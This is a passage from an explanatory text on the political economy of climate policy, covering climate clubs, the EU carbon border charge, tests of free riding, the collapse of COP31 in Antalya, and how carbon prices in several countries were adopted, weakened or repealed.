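With ten identical countries, a country gained 31.5 more by leaving the full treaty than by staying. A tariff that costs an outsider more than 31.5 keeps all ten inside. In Nordhaus's simulations, fairly small tariffs were enough to hold a large club together at moderate carbon prices, but keeping members became harder as the club's required price rose. A club is also hard to start, because while it is small, outsiders lose little by paying its tariffs and can retaliate with their own.

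No government has founded such a club. The closest thing in operation is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, at the price that European producers pay for permits. Its purpose, however, is to stop European factories from losing business to, or moving to, places where emissions are free.

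The EU's carbon charge on imports took effect on 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. The first payments are due to start in February 2027, when importers can buy certificates for goods they brought in during 2026. These payments will be small, because European producers still receive most of their permits free and the EU lowers the charge to match. The free permits end in 2034.

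Making a tonne of steel in a coal-fired furnace emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide. If EU permits cost 80 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge on importing that steel is 160 euros. If the steelmaker has already paid 50 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer owes only the remaining 60 euros. The steelmaker's government therefore has a reason to introduce its own carbon price and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. But this incentive covers only goods sold to Europe. The government can still leave most of the work of cutting emissions to other countries, because the charge doesn't apply to its power stations, cars or goods sold at home.

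Some of Europe's trading partners have moved toward carbon pricing, as the EU hoped. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a market in emission permits, and in the same year China extended its own market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. Both countries also had other motives. Britain scheduled a border charge similar to the EU's for January 2027.

Other countries have resisted the charge. Russia brought a complaint against it to the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India pressed for relief in its trade talks with the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reported that developing countries complained about it again at the UN climate talks in November 2026. They wrote for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries and objects that Europe decided alone to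 tax exporters who did much less to cause the problem. A tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed would meet the same objection on a larger scale.

The right policy depends on why governments hold back from cutting emissions. If they fear that their factories will lose out to foreign rivals, a border charge addresses that concern. If they are content to let others make the cuts, they will need a penalty or a reward. Schmidt and colleagues designed their test partly to distinguish between these motives.

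### Whether larger countries charge more

If governments free ride as the model assumes, the formula for the selfish price implies that large countries should charge more for carbon than small ones, which anyone can check. If governments instead care about the whole world, a country's size should make no difference to its carbon price.

Schmidt and colleagues compared the carbon price in each of 195 countries with the country's share of the world's population, using mostly 2020 figures. They averaged each price over all of the country's emissions, so a high tax on a few factories counts for little, and they counted a country without a carbon price as zero. For every additional percentage point of population, the price was 22 cents lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

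If the best price is 200 dollars, the model implies that the price should be 2 dollars higher for every point. The study's statistics imply a margin of error from roughly 85 cents lower to 40 cents higher. Two dollars is well outside this range, but the range does not exclude the model for governments that put the damage to the whole world at 40 dollars a tonne or less.

The result was the same without China and India, whose size could distort it. It also held among 45 European countries alone and among the 40 countries that had a carbon price. Among these 40, there was no sign that larger countries charge more for carbon, whichever combination of other factors was taken into account. These factors were income, emissions and expected climate damage per person, the quality of government, air pollution, and the weight of fossil fuels and industry in the economy.

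Three rich countries show how far off the formula can be. The table uses a best price of 200 dollars.

| | Share of world population | Selfish price | Actual average price, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | $8.50 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 1.6% | $3.20 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 0.13% | $0.26 | $67.40 |

Sweden charged about 260 times the price the model predicts. Its EU membership explains only a little of this, since the whole EU, acting as one selfish country, would charge about 11 dollars. A Swedish government that valued a benefit to a foreigner at about a third of the same benefit to a Swede would charge 67 dollars. Or the government may have had reasons the model leaves out, such as wanting to set an example or needing revenue to replace other taxes. Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that lowered income taxes.

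The American price is a problem for the model because it is less than a tenth of the 8.50 dollars that a government concerned only with Americans would have charged. Something other than free riding must have held it down. Some political scientists argue that conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free riding between them.

Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey of climate policy experts involved in the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The experts most often named opposition from special interests, such as heavy industry, as an important obstacle. They named free riding less often than most of the other options.

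The test is therefore good evidence that governments do not calculate as the standard model assumes. It is much weaker evidence on whether free riding matters, because it only compares how countries rank against each other, and both 0.73 and 8.50 dollars are tiny compared with 200. If every government left most of the work to the rest of the world, regardless of its own size, prices would be low everywhere and show no pattern by population, and Schmidt and colleagues would have got the same result.

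Domestic opposition could also hide the pattern. If coal and oil interests keep a large country's carbon price below $1, its selfish price of $8.50 has no effect on the price it sets. Without that opposition, the price might rise to $8.50 and stop there, still $191.50 below the best price. On this reading, both obstacles are real, and free riding becomes visible only after a country has overcome domestic opposition.

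Carbon prices are also only one kind of climate policy. Governments tax petrol, set standards for cars and subsidise solar panels, and the United States has relied on such measures much more than on a carbon price. The study controls for many differences between countries, but it has only 40 observations for eight explanatory variables. Repeating the test with a measure of all climate policies together would be more convincing.

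### Consensus in Antalya

Governments try to limit free riding by agreeing on common commitments at the annual UN climate conference. COP31, held in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, ran two days over and became the longest on record. It was the first in 17 years to end without an overall agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *Marathon climate summit officially ends in stalemate* (2026).

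The nearly 200 countries in the UN climate talks decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision (The Local, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). They never agreed on a voting procedure, so they cannot vote when consensus fails. A text passes only if every country prefers it to no text.

The text was the "Antalya Pact", a summary of the conference's main political messages. Turkey chaired the conference, and Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, led the negotiations. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, countries had agreed to a "transition away" from fossil fuels. The final draft in Antalya referred to the Dubai agreement in general terms but left those words out. Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that the draft also promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. At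 least 32 countries rejected the draft, including the EU's members, the UK and several countries especially exposed to climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

People disagree about whose fault this was. The EU blamed Russia and Saudi Arabia (Kurmelovs, 2026, *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change*). Bowen gave some support to that view, saying that the EU and others insisted on the fossil fuel wording while Saudi Arabia insisted "these words must be out" (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP We Need #7*). The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, replied that the producers had been willing to accept the final text and the EU had not.

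Chatterjee and Kung also hold the EU responsible. They report, relying partly on unnamed sources, that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition, while many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults. They add that the organisers stopped consulting several groups of developing countries three days before the end.

The other complaint was about money. African countries objected that the draft promised to triple funding for adaptation (protection against the effects of warming) by 2035 but gave no starting level. The organisers had also dropped a proposal for at least 120 billion dollars a year. Jen Iris Allan, who watched the final session, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that the EU's delegates left the hall to brief the press while poorer countries were still speaking about finance. She thinks this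 is why the story about fossil fuels reached the public first.

Journalists wrote that 130 countries had defended the fossil fuel wording, but 130 was the number that had backed a letter, and Allan points out that far fewer objected in the hall. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the EU's demand. The two figures cannot both be right, since there are fewer than 200 countries.

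Because the deal needed consensus, there is no single answer to who blocked it. The EU refused a text without the disputed words and Saudi Arabia refused one with them, so either draft would have met an objection, and whichever side objected would have looked like the culprit. The EU was the one to object because the draft put forward left the words out.

Saudi Arabia's position also differs from that of a free rider, who gains when others cut their emissions. A country that depends on selling oil loses, because the others buy less of it. *17年来首次！COP31无果而终* (钱, 2026), a Chinese business report on the talks, links the Saudi stance to an economy that officials expected to shrink by 3.6 per cent in 2026 after war disrupted oil exports. Countries also disagreed over who should pay for adaptation. Much of what divided them in Antalya was therefore a conflict over gains and losses, which better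 climate science would not have settled.

Al Gore, the former US vice president, called it "literally insane" that oil producers could block action and proposed deciding by supermajority, according to Al-Monitor's *Gore blasts 'insane' Saudi veto power at climate talks* (2026). Papua New Guinea and Mexico had already formally proposed allowing votes. The conference in Antalya set their proposal aside on the first day, as Goodfellow (2026) noted in *The COP we need*.

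Voting might not have produced the result Gore wanted. A three-quarters majority takes about 150 votes, so about 50 countries can block a text. Only about 32 rejected the Antalya Pact, so it could well have passed without mentioning the transition away from fossil fuels. A text that mentioned it would have fallen short even if all 130 countries that backed the letter had voted for it. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed almost all of their votes.

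A vote also cannot make the losing side comply. Saudi Arabia would have kept its oil policy whatever the majority wrote, just as a country that leaves Barrett's treaty keeps its coal plants. A majority rule would let willing countries adopt clearer common goals, which may help them judge what the others intend, but each country would still gain just as much by leaving emissions cuts to others.

Governments can already cooperate without unanimity outside the formal process. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that although the pact failed, the conference adopted many narrower decisions and around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. The worldwide share is now just over 20 per cent, according to Global Issues' *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (2026), which attributes the interest in electrification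 partly to energy security and economic growth. A country keeps those benefits for itself.

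## Political will: who gains, who loses and whether a policy lasts

The average American carbon price was only 73 cents in 2020. Free riding on other countries cannot explain a price that low, since a government that cared only about its own country would have charged more than ten times as much. A better explanation is a lack of political will, which can mean that the people who want a policy lack the power to adopt it, would lose too much by adopting it, or cannot stop their successors from undoing it.

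A policy can fail because its supporters lack the votes to pass it or because a later government repeals it. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill for a national carbon market by 219 votes to 212. The president supported the bill and was willing to accept the political risk, but it needed 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Senate leaders gave up on it in 2010 because they could not find them. Australia's parliament did adopt a carbon price, but the next government abolished it two years after it began.

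### Conflict inside countries

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that conflict within countries over who gains and who loses explains climate policy better than free riding between countries. If fear of free riding drove policy, they reasoned, governments would make their own efforts depend on those of others and would do little until a treaty limited free riding. If domestic conflict drives policy, a government acts when a policy's supporters defeat its opponents at home, whatever happens abroad.

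President George W. Bush's decision to abandon the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001 tested whether other governments would act on climate change without the United States, which produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide. Governments willing to act only if others did had a strong reason to withdraw too. The EU's members and Japan still ratified the treaty in 2002, Canada did so at the end of that year, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Finland, Norway and Sweden had introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed.

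Like the United States, Australia announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Its prime minister in 2002, when it made the announcement, was John Howard, who pointed to the absence of the United States and the developing countries. But Australia ratified in December 2007, days after Howard lost power, while the United States was still outside. The countries that stayed in also weakened the protocol in 2001 by letting Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon their forests absorb toward their targets.

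Polls mostly support Aklin and Mildenberger. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) asked people in the United States and 25 other countries whether a country should restrain its use of fossil fuels only if others do the same. They found little support for this, but much more for economic sanctions against polluters, especially those breaking a treaty. People seem to object when other countries cheat, but would rather punish those countries than pollute in response.

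A later result fits the domestic theory less well. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Unconditional pledges by one government raised support for ambitious policy among people in other countries, while conditional pledges did not. Voters therefore care somewhat about what other countries do. In both studies, people could support a policy without paying for it.

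In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It said the country should not sign a treaty binding rich countries unless the treaty also bound developing ones in the same period, or any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution looks like the best evidence for free riding, since the Senate appears to be refusing to pay for emissions cuts while China and India ride free.

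Aklin and Mildenberger see domestic interests behind the resolution. Its main sponsor, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state. The resolution required new obligations for developing countries, which senators knew the negotiators could not deliver because governments had agreed in 1995 that the coming treaty would include none. That condition suited opponents of any climate treaty. But all 95 senators who voted supported the resolution, including John Kerry and others who wanted a treaty. Some of them probably did want developing countries to take on obligations.

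Aklin and Mildenberger also argue that many events fit both theories equally well and can be explained without free riding. This weakens their own case as well as their opponents', because events that fit both theories cannot show whether free riding is present.

### Free riders also act unconditionally

Three years later, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that the standard models imply neither that governments copy each other nor that they do nothing without a treaty. If they are right, the history of climate policy after 2001 is not evidence for or against those models.

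In the game with the pot, keeping the money pays best whatever the other nine players do, so a free rider has no reason to watch them. Selfish countries behave the same way. Sweden's selfish carbon price is 26 cents with or without a treaty, and it stays there if the United States leaves. If each extra tonne does more damage than the last, Sweden's price even rises slightly when the Americans leave.

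Only a narrower model, in which treaty members take each other's losses into account, predicts that the remaining members will do less when one leaves. In the version with ten countries, each of the other nine then makes eight extra units of cuts instead of nine. A government that stayed in the treaty but lowered its target by a ninth would fit this prediction, and the looser forest rules of 2001 come close to that.

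Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their conclusion in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that an unconditional policy is no evidence against free riding. But their defence removes two of the model's testable predictions, so the model needs others. One is that larger countries charge more for carbon, and Schmidt and colleagues found no sign of this when they tested it.

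More complicated models would be harder still to test. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, models countries that learn from each other's green policies but are also tempted to free ride on them. The two effects work in opposite directions, so a government could be influenced by both and show no visible response to its neighbours.

Changes over time within one country are more useful evidence. A country's share of the world's population and its gains from a stable climate barely change from year to year, so if its climate policy reverses within months of an election, the cause is almost certainly domestic.

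### Owners of coal plants and owners of beach houses

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) predict who will fight over climate policy by looking at what people own. Some hold climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, which lose value if governments cut emissions. Others hold climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses and farms in dry areas, which lose value if governments don't. They count labour as an asset too, so a coal miner whose skills nobody else will pay for holds a climate-forcing asset, as the mine's owner does.

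One account of climate politics assumes that valuable assets bring political power. Their owners can pay lobbyists, and politicians hesitate to damage a large industry even when it doesn't ask for anything. Climate policy therefore changes who has power later. A carbon price that lasts ten years shrinks the coal industry, which then has less money to fight it. If the industry blocks the price for ten years, continued warming reduces the value of coastal property and the political power of its owners.

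The theory also explains why the conflict is so bitter. People can usually bargain over a loss of a few per cent, but full decarbonisation would make some assets worthless, and rising seas would do the same to others. Colgan, Green and Hale call this existential politics and ask whether we should have Miami Beach and the Marshall Islands, or coal miners and ExxonMobil. They compare it, only as an analogy, with the abolition of slavery, when the law reduced the value of an asset to zero. Britain's Parliament compensated the slave owners but not the people they had enslaved, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed.

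So far, fossil fuel companies have done more to influence climate policy than people whose assets climate change threatens. The five largest private oil companies spend more than 200 million dollars a year on climate lobbying, according to Colgan, Green and Hale. According to a critique on the website E-International Relations, people with vulnerable assets have hardly mobilised, and even insurers have pushed for climate policy less than environmentalists hoped. The sea may cover the Maldives, yet the country's emissions rose from 0.77 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 1990 to 3.04 in 2016 as it promoted tourism.

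The critique's main explanation is timing. A carbon price hurts a coal company this year, while a beach house may lose most of its value 50 years from now. To an owner who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, losing 300,000 euros in 50 years is equivalent to losing about 26,000 today.

Schwander and Fischer (2024), in *From a cultural to a distributive issue*, add the people who gain from climate policy itself, such as wind-farm workers and battery makers. These people gain as soon as the policy starts, so they are more likely to defend it than owners of beach houses, whose gains come later. Renewable energy employed 12.7 million people worldwide in 2021.

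### Why small groups beat large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with much at stake often defeat many people with a little at stake. Suppose a climate policy gives 9 million people 40 euros each and costs ten companies 20 million euros each. The winners gain 360 million euros in total and the companies lose 200 million, so the country as a whole is better off.

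Suppose that joining a campaign takes up time worth 60 euros. Someone who would gain less than that from the policy won't join for the money, even if they were certain to decide the outcome. A company that would lose 20 million euros, by contrast, has a financial reason to spend a million on lobbying if that raises the chance of stopping the policy by more than 5 percentage points. The companies can also share the cost, since ten of them can easily meet and agree how to split it.

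Free riding therefore happens within countries as well as between them, because each of the 9 million would like the others to do the campaigning. Here, the people who would lose from the policy win the political conflict because those who would gain from it free ride, so domestic conflict and free riding, often presented as rival explanations, work together.

Schwander and Fischer say the usual result is opposition from a small but organised and highly motivated group. The losers often live close together, in mining regions or in the countryside, where they can decide who wins a seat in parliament. Farmers make up only about 4 per cent of the EU's workers. But in 2023 and 2024 they blocked motorways and dumped manure outside government buildings to protest against EU environmental laws, and the European Commission delayed or relaxed several measures, as Behavioral Scientist's *Climate Change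 Is Getting Worse. Why Don't We See More Action?* recounts.

Olson's argument has exceptions. Many people join environmental groups for reasons other than money, and voting takes less time than campaigning. A majority whose members each have a small stake can win an election if a party makes the issue prominent.

Better knowledge does not make a policy's winners as likely to campaign as its losers. Schwander and Fischer point out that people act on their interests only if they know what those are, and many don't know how climate change or climate policy will affect them. But suppose everyone learned exactly what the policy would do to them. The 9 million people who would gain 40 euros each would still have no reason to spend 60 euros on a campaign, while a coal worker who would lose her job would have a strong reason to go to the next union meeting.

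Skilled reasoning also helps those who pay for it. From the late 1970s onward, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately, and the company later funded groups that cast doubt on climate science. Its managers had better information than most governments and used it to protect the business.

### A promise that the next government can break

Even after a climate policy becomes law, it works only if firms believe it will last. A firm that builds a clean steel plant today will run it for decades, so the carbon price over the next 20 years matters more to it than this year's price.

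Suppose a plant saves its owner 100 a year in carbon charges for 20 years, spread evenly through each year. If the owner discounts the future at a rate r, the savings are worth 100 × (1 − e^(−20r)) / r today, or 1,264 when r is 5 per cent. If there is also a steady 10 per cent annual risk of repeal, each future payment is discounted both for the wait and for the chance that the charge will have been repealed by then, so the risk adds to the discount rate. This raises r to 15 per cent and reduces the value of the savings to 633.

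| Yearly risk of repeal | Chance that the price lasts 20 years | Value of the savings | Yearly saving needed for a value of 1,264 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,264 | 100 |
| 3% | 55% | 998 | 127 |
| 10% | 14% | 633 | 200 |
| 20% | 2% | 397 | 318 |

If the clean plant costs 1,000 more than a dirty one, the owner builds it when the carbon price is certain to last, but even a 3 per cent yearly risk of repeal is enough to stop the investment. A government facing a 10 per cent yearly risk could double the price to compensate, but a higher price also costs opponents more and gives the next government a stronger reason to abolish it. The full price with a 10 per cent risk is worth 632 to the owner, the same as a price half as high that nobody expects to change.

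A government may repeal its own climate policy. It wants firms to expect a high carbon price so that they build wind farms. Once built, the wind farms will run whatever the carbon price is, because wind is free, so the government can then cut the price to please drivers. Firms that foresee this don't build. Economists call this a commitment problem, because a promise that would benefit everyone fails when nobody can make it binding.

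Commitment problems also hinder deals with the losers. Coal companies will reject compensation that a later government could cancel. Colgan, Green and Hale point out that companies may also refuse an offer now because they expect a better one later. A contract that courts can enforce is one way to overcome distrust of later governments. Germany used one to promise its lignite (brown coal) companies about 4.35 billion euros for closing their plants by 2038.

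### Reversals since 2014

Australia's Labor government put a price on the emissions of large polluters in July 2012. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition promised to abolish it and won the election of September 2013. The Senate rejected his repeal bills in March 2014, according to *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15* (St John and Swoboda 2014), a briefing by the parliament's researchers. When new senators took their seats on 1 July, Abbott's coalition held 33 seats and needed 39 votes to pass a bill.

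That left the decision with a few senators from small parties, especially the three who followed Clive Palmer, a mining businessman. They withdrew their support at the last minute and then restored it, and on 17 July 2014 the Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal (Parry, 2014, *Australia abolishes divisive carbon tax*). The price was then 24.15 Australian dollars a tonne (Oil & Gas Journal, 2014, *Australia repeals carbon tax legislation*). A firm that had spent 1,000 on the clean plant in the example would have saved about 190 before the charge ended.

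Free riding by other countries does not explain why Australia repealed its carbon price when it did. China had just finished launching seven trial carbon markets, and about 40 countries already charged for carbon emissions. Palmer proposed a replacement market that would begin only when Australia's main trading partners had one too. Since those partners included the United States, St John and Swoboda thought it unlikely to start in the foreseeable future. Like the Byrd-Hagel resolution in the United States, the proposal made one country's action depend on steps that others were unlikely to take.

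Palmer's party refused to abolish two other bodies from the same package, and both survived. The Climate Change Authority advises the government, and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation lends to clean projects. The corporation earned a profit and brought in private money, and a wide range of groups defended it.

Canada's reversal is harder to fit to Olson's theory. From 2019 the federal government charged for carbon in petrol and heating fuel and returned the money to households. The charge had reached 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, when Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. Removing it was one of his first actions (Krugel, 2025, *From the gas tank to the furnace, consumer carbon charge disappears*). Carney's own party had introduced the charge, and the opposition had campaigned against it for two years. His party won the election four weeks after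 the charge ended.

Canada's government set its consumer carbon price to zero from 1 April 2025 through regulations, which didn't need a vote in parliament (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). The law let the cabinet end the charge in weeks, whereas Australia's Senate had held up repeal for almost eight months.

The government kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters, although on Olson's account they should have been the first to escape it because they are few and organised. One reason may be that they had already won most of what they wanted. The industrial price applies only to emissions above a set standard, and the government says it designs such systems to keep costs low for firms facing foreign competition. Drivers had no such protection and saw the charge every time they filled up.

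The United States tried subsidies instead. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity and electric cars until at least 2032, partly in the hope that the factories and jobs they created would make the law hard to repeal. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. In July 2025 a new majority ended most of the credits early, again by a 51 to 50 Senate vote that the vice president decided. Credits for buying electric cars stopped that September, and wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

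The subsidies had created beneficiaries in Republican districts, but these were not strong enough to prevent cuts. In March 2025, 21 Republican members of the House publicly asked their leaders to protect the energy credits, and nearly all of them then voted for the law that cut the credits back. The beneficiaries did help credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy last much longer than others. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its emission limits for cars, although the evidence for that danger had grown stronger since 2009.

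The European Union is better protected against sudden reversals, because changing its climate laws takes a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. Its retreats have been partial. In March 2026 it made a 90 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2040 legally binding, but in the same decision it postponed its second carbon market by a year, according to ICAP's *EU officially adopts the 2040 climate target* (2026). This market, which will cover fuel for heating and road transport, is now due to open in 2028.

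In October ministers also doubled, from 20 million to 40 million, the number of extra permits the EU can release if the price in the new market rises above 45 euros a tonne (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026). This protects households from price spikes but also reduces the reward for anyone who invests expecting high prices.

The older carbon market, which covers power stations and heavy industry, may also change. Its cap on emissions falls each year by a percentage of a fixed baseline. Under current law the yearly cut rises to 4.4 per cent and the cap reaches zero around 2040. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed cuts of 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 per cent a year from 2036 to 2040, according to Linklaters' *Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*. The cuts would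 total 27 per cent of the baseline over the decade, instead of about 44 per cent. Companies that presented plans for climate investment would also receive free permits for longer, according to Dwyer (2026), *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*.

Permits lost only 1.16 euros, about 1.4 per cent, on the day the plans leaked, and closed at 79.51 euros (OPIS, *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*). Traders had probably expected the change or judged it small. In November a leaked compromise offered industry further protection from rising carbon costs (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). Six days later, eight member states warned that more delay to the new market for heating and transport fuel would jeopardise investment in clean technology, which is the effect expected from repeal risk (Euronews, *Eight EU countries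 draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026).

### What better reasoning would change

Voters who misjudge how climate policy affects them would support more of it if they understood it better. In Canada, a family of four in Ontario got a carbon tax rebate of 302 dollars in April 2025, the last of the quarterly payments. A family that had burned 1,000 litres of petrol and 30 gigajoules of natural gas in three months would have paid about 296 dollars in direct charges, so many families with smaller cars or homes came out ahead. Schwander and Fischer report that opposition to carbon taxes is lower in survey experiments when the money is returned to households, but they doubt that many people outside the experiments understand such schemes or believe in them.

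More accurate beliefs would also confirm some opponents' fears. A rural family with two long commutes might learn that it does lose money, even after a carbon rebate. Rational voters may still not find out whether they gain or lose. One vote almost never decides an election, so a person who cares only about the practical result has little reason to spend an evening studying carbon rebates. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance in the 1950s.

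Officials have more to gain from knowledge, especially of politics. They could pay rebates in a form that people notice, compensate a mining region before its mines close, or accept a lower carbon price that the opposition will keep. Australia's experience suggests setting up a lender or agency that has its own defenders as part of the policy, and Canada's suggests writing the rate into a law that only parliament can change. Such measures lower the risk of repeal but cannot remove it. Abbott understood the purpose of Labor's carbon price but abolished it because his voters and his party wanted it gone.

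Better forecasts would increase clean investment only in countries where firms now overestimate the risk that a climate law will be repealed. In Australia in 2012, a company that expected the carbon price to last would have built a clean plant, but one that correctly forecast its repeal after the next election would not have.

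## Trust in governments and experts

Voters have to forecast what governments will do, just as firms do. Suppose a government proposes a carbon tax and promises to return the money in equal payments to every adult. A voter who would gain financially still has to believe that the payments will arrive, that they will continue for as long as the tax does, and that the tax will cut emissions. She can't check any of this before she votes. She has to rely on current and future ministers to make the payments, and on economists to estimate how drivers and firms will react to higher prices.

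### A refund that may not come

In 2019 two economists asked French voters about a tax of 50 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and fund a payment of 110 euros a year to every adult. A woman who lives alone and would spend 80 euros a year more on fuel under such a tax would gain 30 euros if the government paid the refund. But she is certain to pay the 80 euros, because the tax is included in the price of petrol, while the refund depends on the government keeping its promise. If she thinks the government is 60 per cent likely to keep it, the refund is worth 66 euros and she expects to lose 14. She expects to gain only if she is more than 73 per cent sure of the refund (80 divided by 110).

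| Extra fuel cost a year | Gain if the refund comes | Expected result if it is 60% likely | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | €80 | +€36 | 27% |
| €80 | €30 | −€14 | 73% |
| €100 | €10 | −€34 | 91% |

Distrust of government reduces support for a climate plan most among people who would gain only a little from it. Someone who burns very little fuel would gain more, so she has reason to accept the plan even if she barely trusts the government.

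The refund also has to last. If a later government repealed the whole scheme, the woman would lose only her future gains. A government that dropped the refund but kept the tax would hurt her more. Suppose the first refund is certain, but in each later year there is a 10 per cent chance that the government ends the refund for good. Over ten years she pays 800 euros and can expect about 6.5 refunds, worth 716 euros in total, so on average she loses 84 euros instead of gaining the promised 300. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, she gains 83 euros on average. Hardly any voter could say whether the risk is nearer 5 or 10 per cent.

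Suppose she also cares about the climate and would pay 25 euros a year for a tax that cut emissions. That would outweigh the 14 euros she expects to lose when the refund is 60 per cent likely only if she is more than 56 per cent sure that the tax will work. So if she doubts the economists as well as the ministers, she will vote no.

The woman makes no mistake in her reasoning, and a course in probability would not change her vote, but better information about whether the government keeps its promises could change it in either direction.

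### French voters after the yellow vests

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at 7 euros a tonne. By 2018 it had reached 44.60 euros, and the government planned to raise it to 86.20 by 2022. In November 2018, when fuel prices were already high, people across the country put on the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry and began blocking roads. The government dropped the planned increases.

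*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports a survey about the 50-euro tax and its refund, conducted in February and March 2019 with over 3,000 people chosen to represent the French population. Only 10 per cent approved and 70 per cent rejected it, yet the two economists estimated from household spending data that 70 per cent of households would gain money. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel than rich ones but fewer euros, so an equal refund more than covers the tax for most of them.

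Only 14 per cent of respondents thought their own household would gain, 20 per cent believed that the plan would help poorer households, and 17 per cent that it would reduce pollution and fight climate change. Douenne and Fabre checked whether people had overlooked that drivers use less fuel when it costs more, but respondents estimated that reaction correctly in another question. Even assuming that nobody would cut their fuel use would not fully explain why so few expected to gain.

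To test whether these beliefs caused the opposition, the economists offered some respondents versions of the plan that paid only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. A person whose income was just above that of the poorest third might by chance see the version for the poorest 40 per cent and qualify, or the one for the poorest 30 per cent and miss out. Comparing such people separates the effect of expecting to gain from the effect of being poor. Becoming convinced of a financial gain raised the likelihood of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points. The economists also told a random group about the scientific consensus that carbon taxes work. Becoming convinced that the tax would cut emissions raised the likelihood of accepting it by 40 percentage points.

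But few people became convinced. When the plan paid only the poorest fifth, 43 per cent of those who qualified accepted it, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not. If being convinced raises acceptance by 50 percentage points, this 7-point difference suggests that qualifying for the payment convinced only about one person in seven. This estimate is rough because the two groups also differ in income. An earlier version of the study, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020), concluded that correcting the three mistaken beliefs would be enough for a majority to approve, but that new information could persuade only a small minority.

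Respondents correctly took into account information suggesting that they would lose, but tended to discard information suggesting that they would gain. The two economists wrote that this is "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning". Motivated reasoning means bending the evidence to fit what one already wants to believe.

Distrust alone could produce this pattern in someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a man thinks the tax is equally likely to leave him better or worse off. If an honest adviser who is right nine times out of ten tells him he will gain, his estimate of the chance of gaining rises to 90 per cent. If the adviser says he will lose, it falls to 10 per cent. Now suppose he suspects that the adviser is promoting the tax, and would promise a gain to 90 per cent of the people who will gain but also to 60 per cent of those who will lose. A promised gain then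 raises his estimate only to 60 per cent, while a predicted loss lowers it to 20 per cent. The predicted loss is more convincing because it goes against the adviser's interest.

The bias against good news was stronger among people who already opposed the tax or felt close to the yellow vests. Motivated reasoning predicts this, but those people probably also trusted the government least, so distrust could also explain it, and the survey does not separate the two explanations. The information came from researchers rather than ministers, so if people ignored it out of distrust, that distrust had spread from the government to experts.

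The 10 per cent approval in the early 2019 survey was also partly a reaction to events at the time. In other polls, before and after the protests, about half of the French population accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax, although the questions were not the same.

### Trust, fairness and knowledge in other countries

Researchers pooled 89 datasets from 33 countries, covering 119,465 people, to find out how strongly fifteen factors were linked to support for climate taxes and laws. The strongest links were with whether people thought a policy was fair and whether they thought it would work. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly linked to support.

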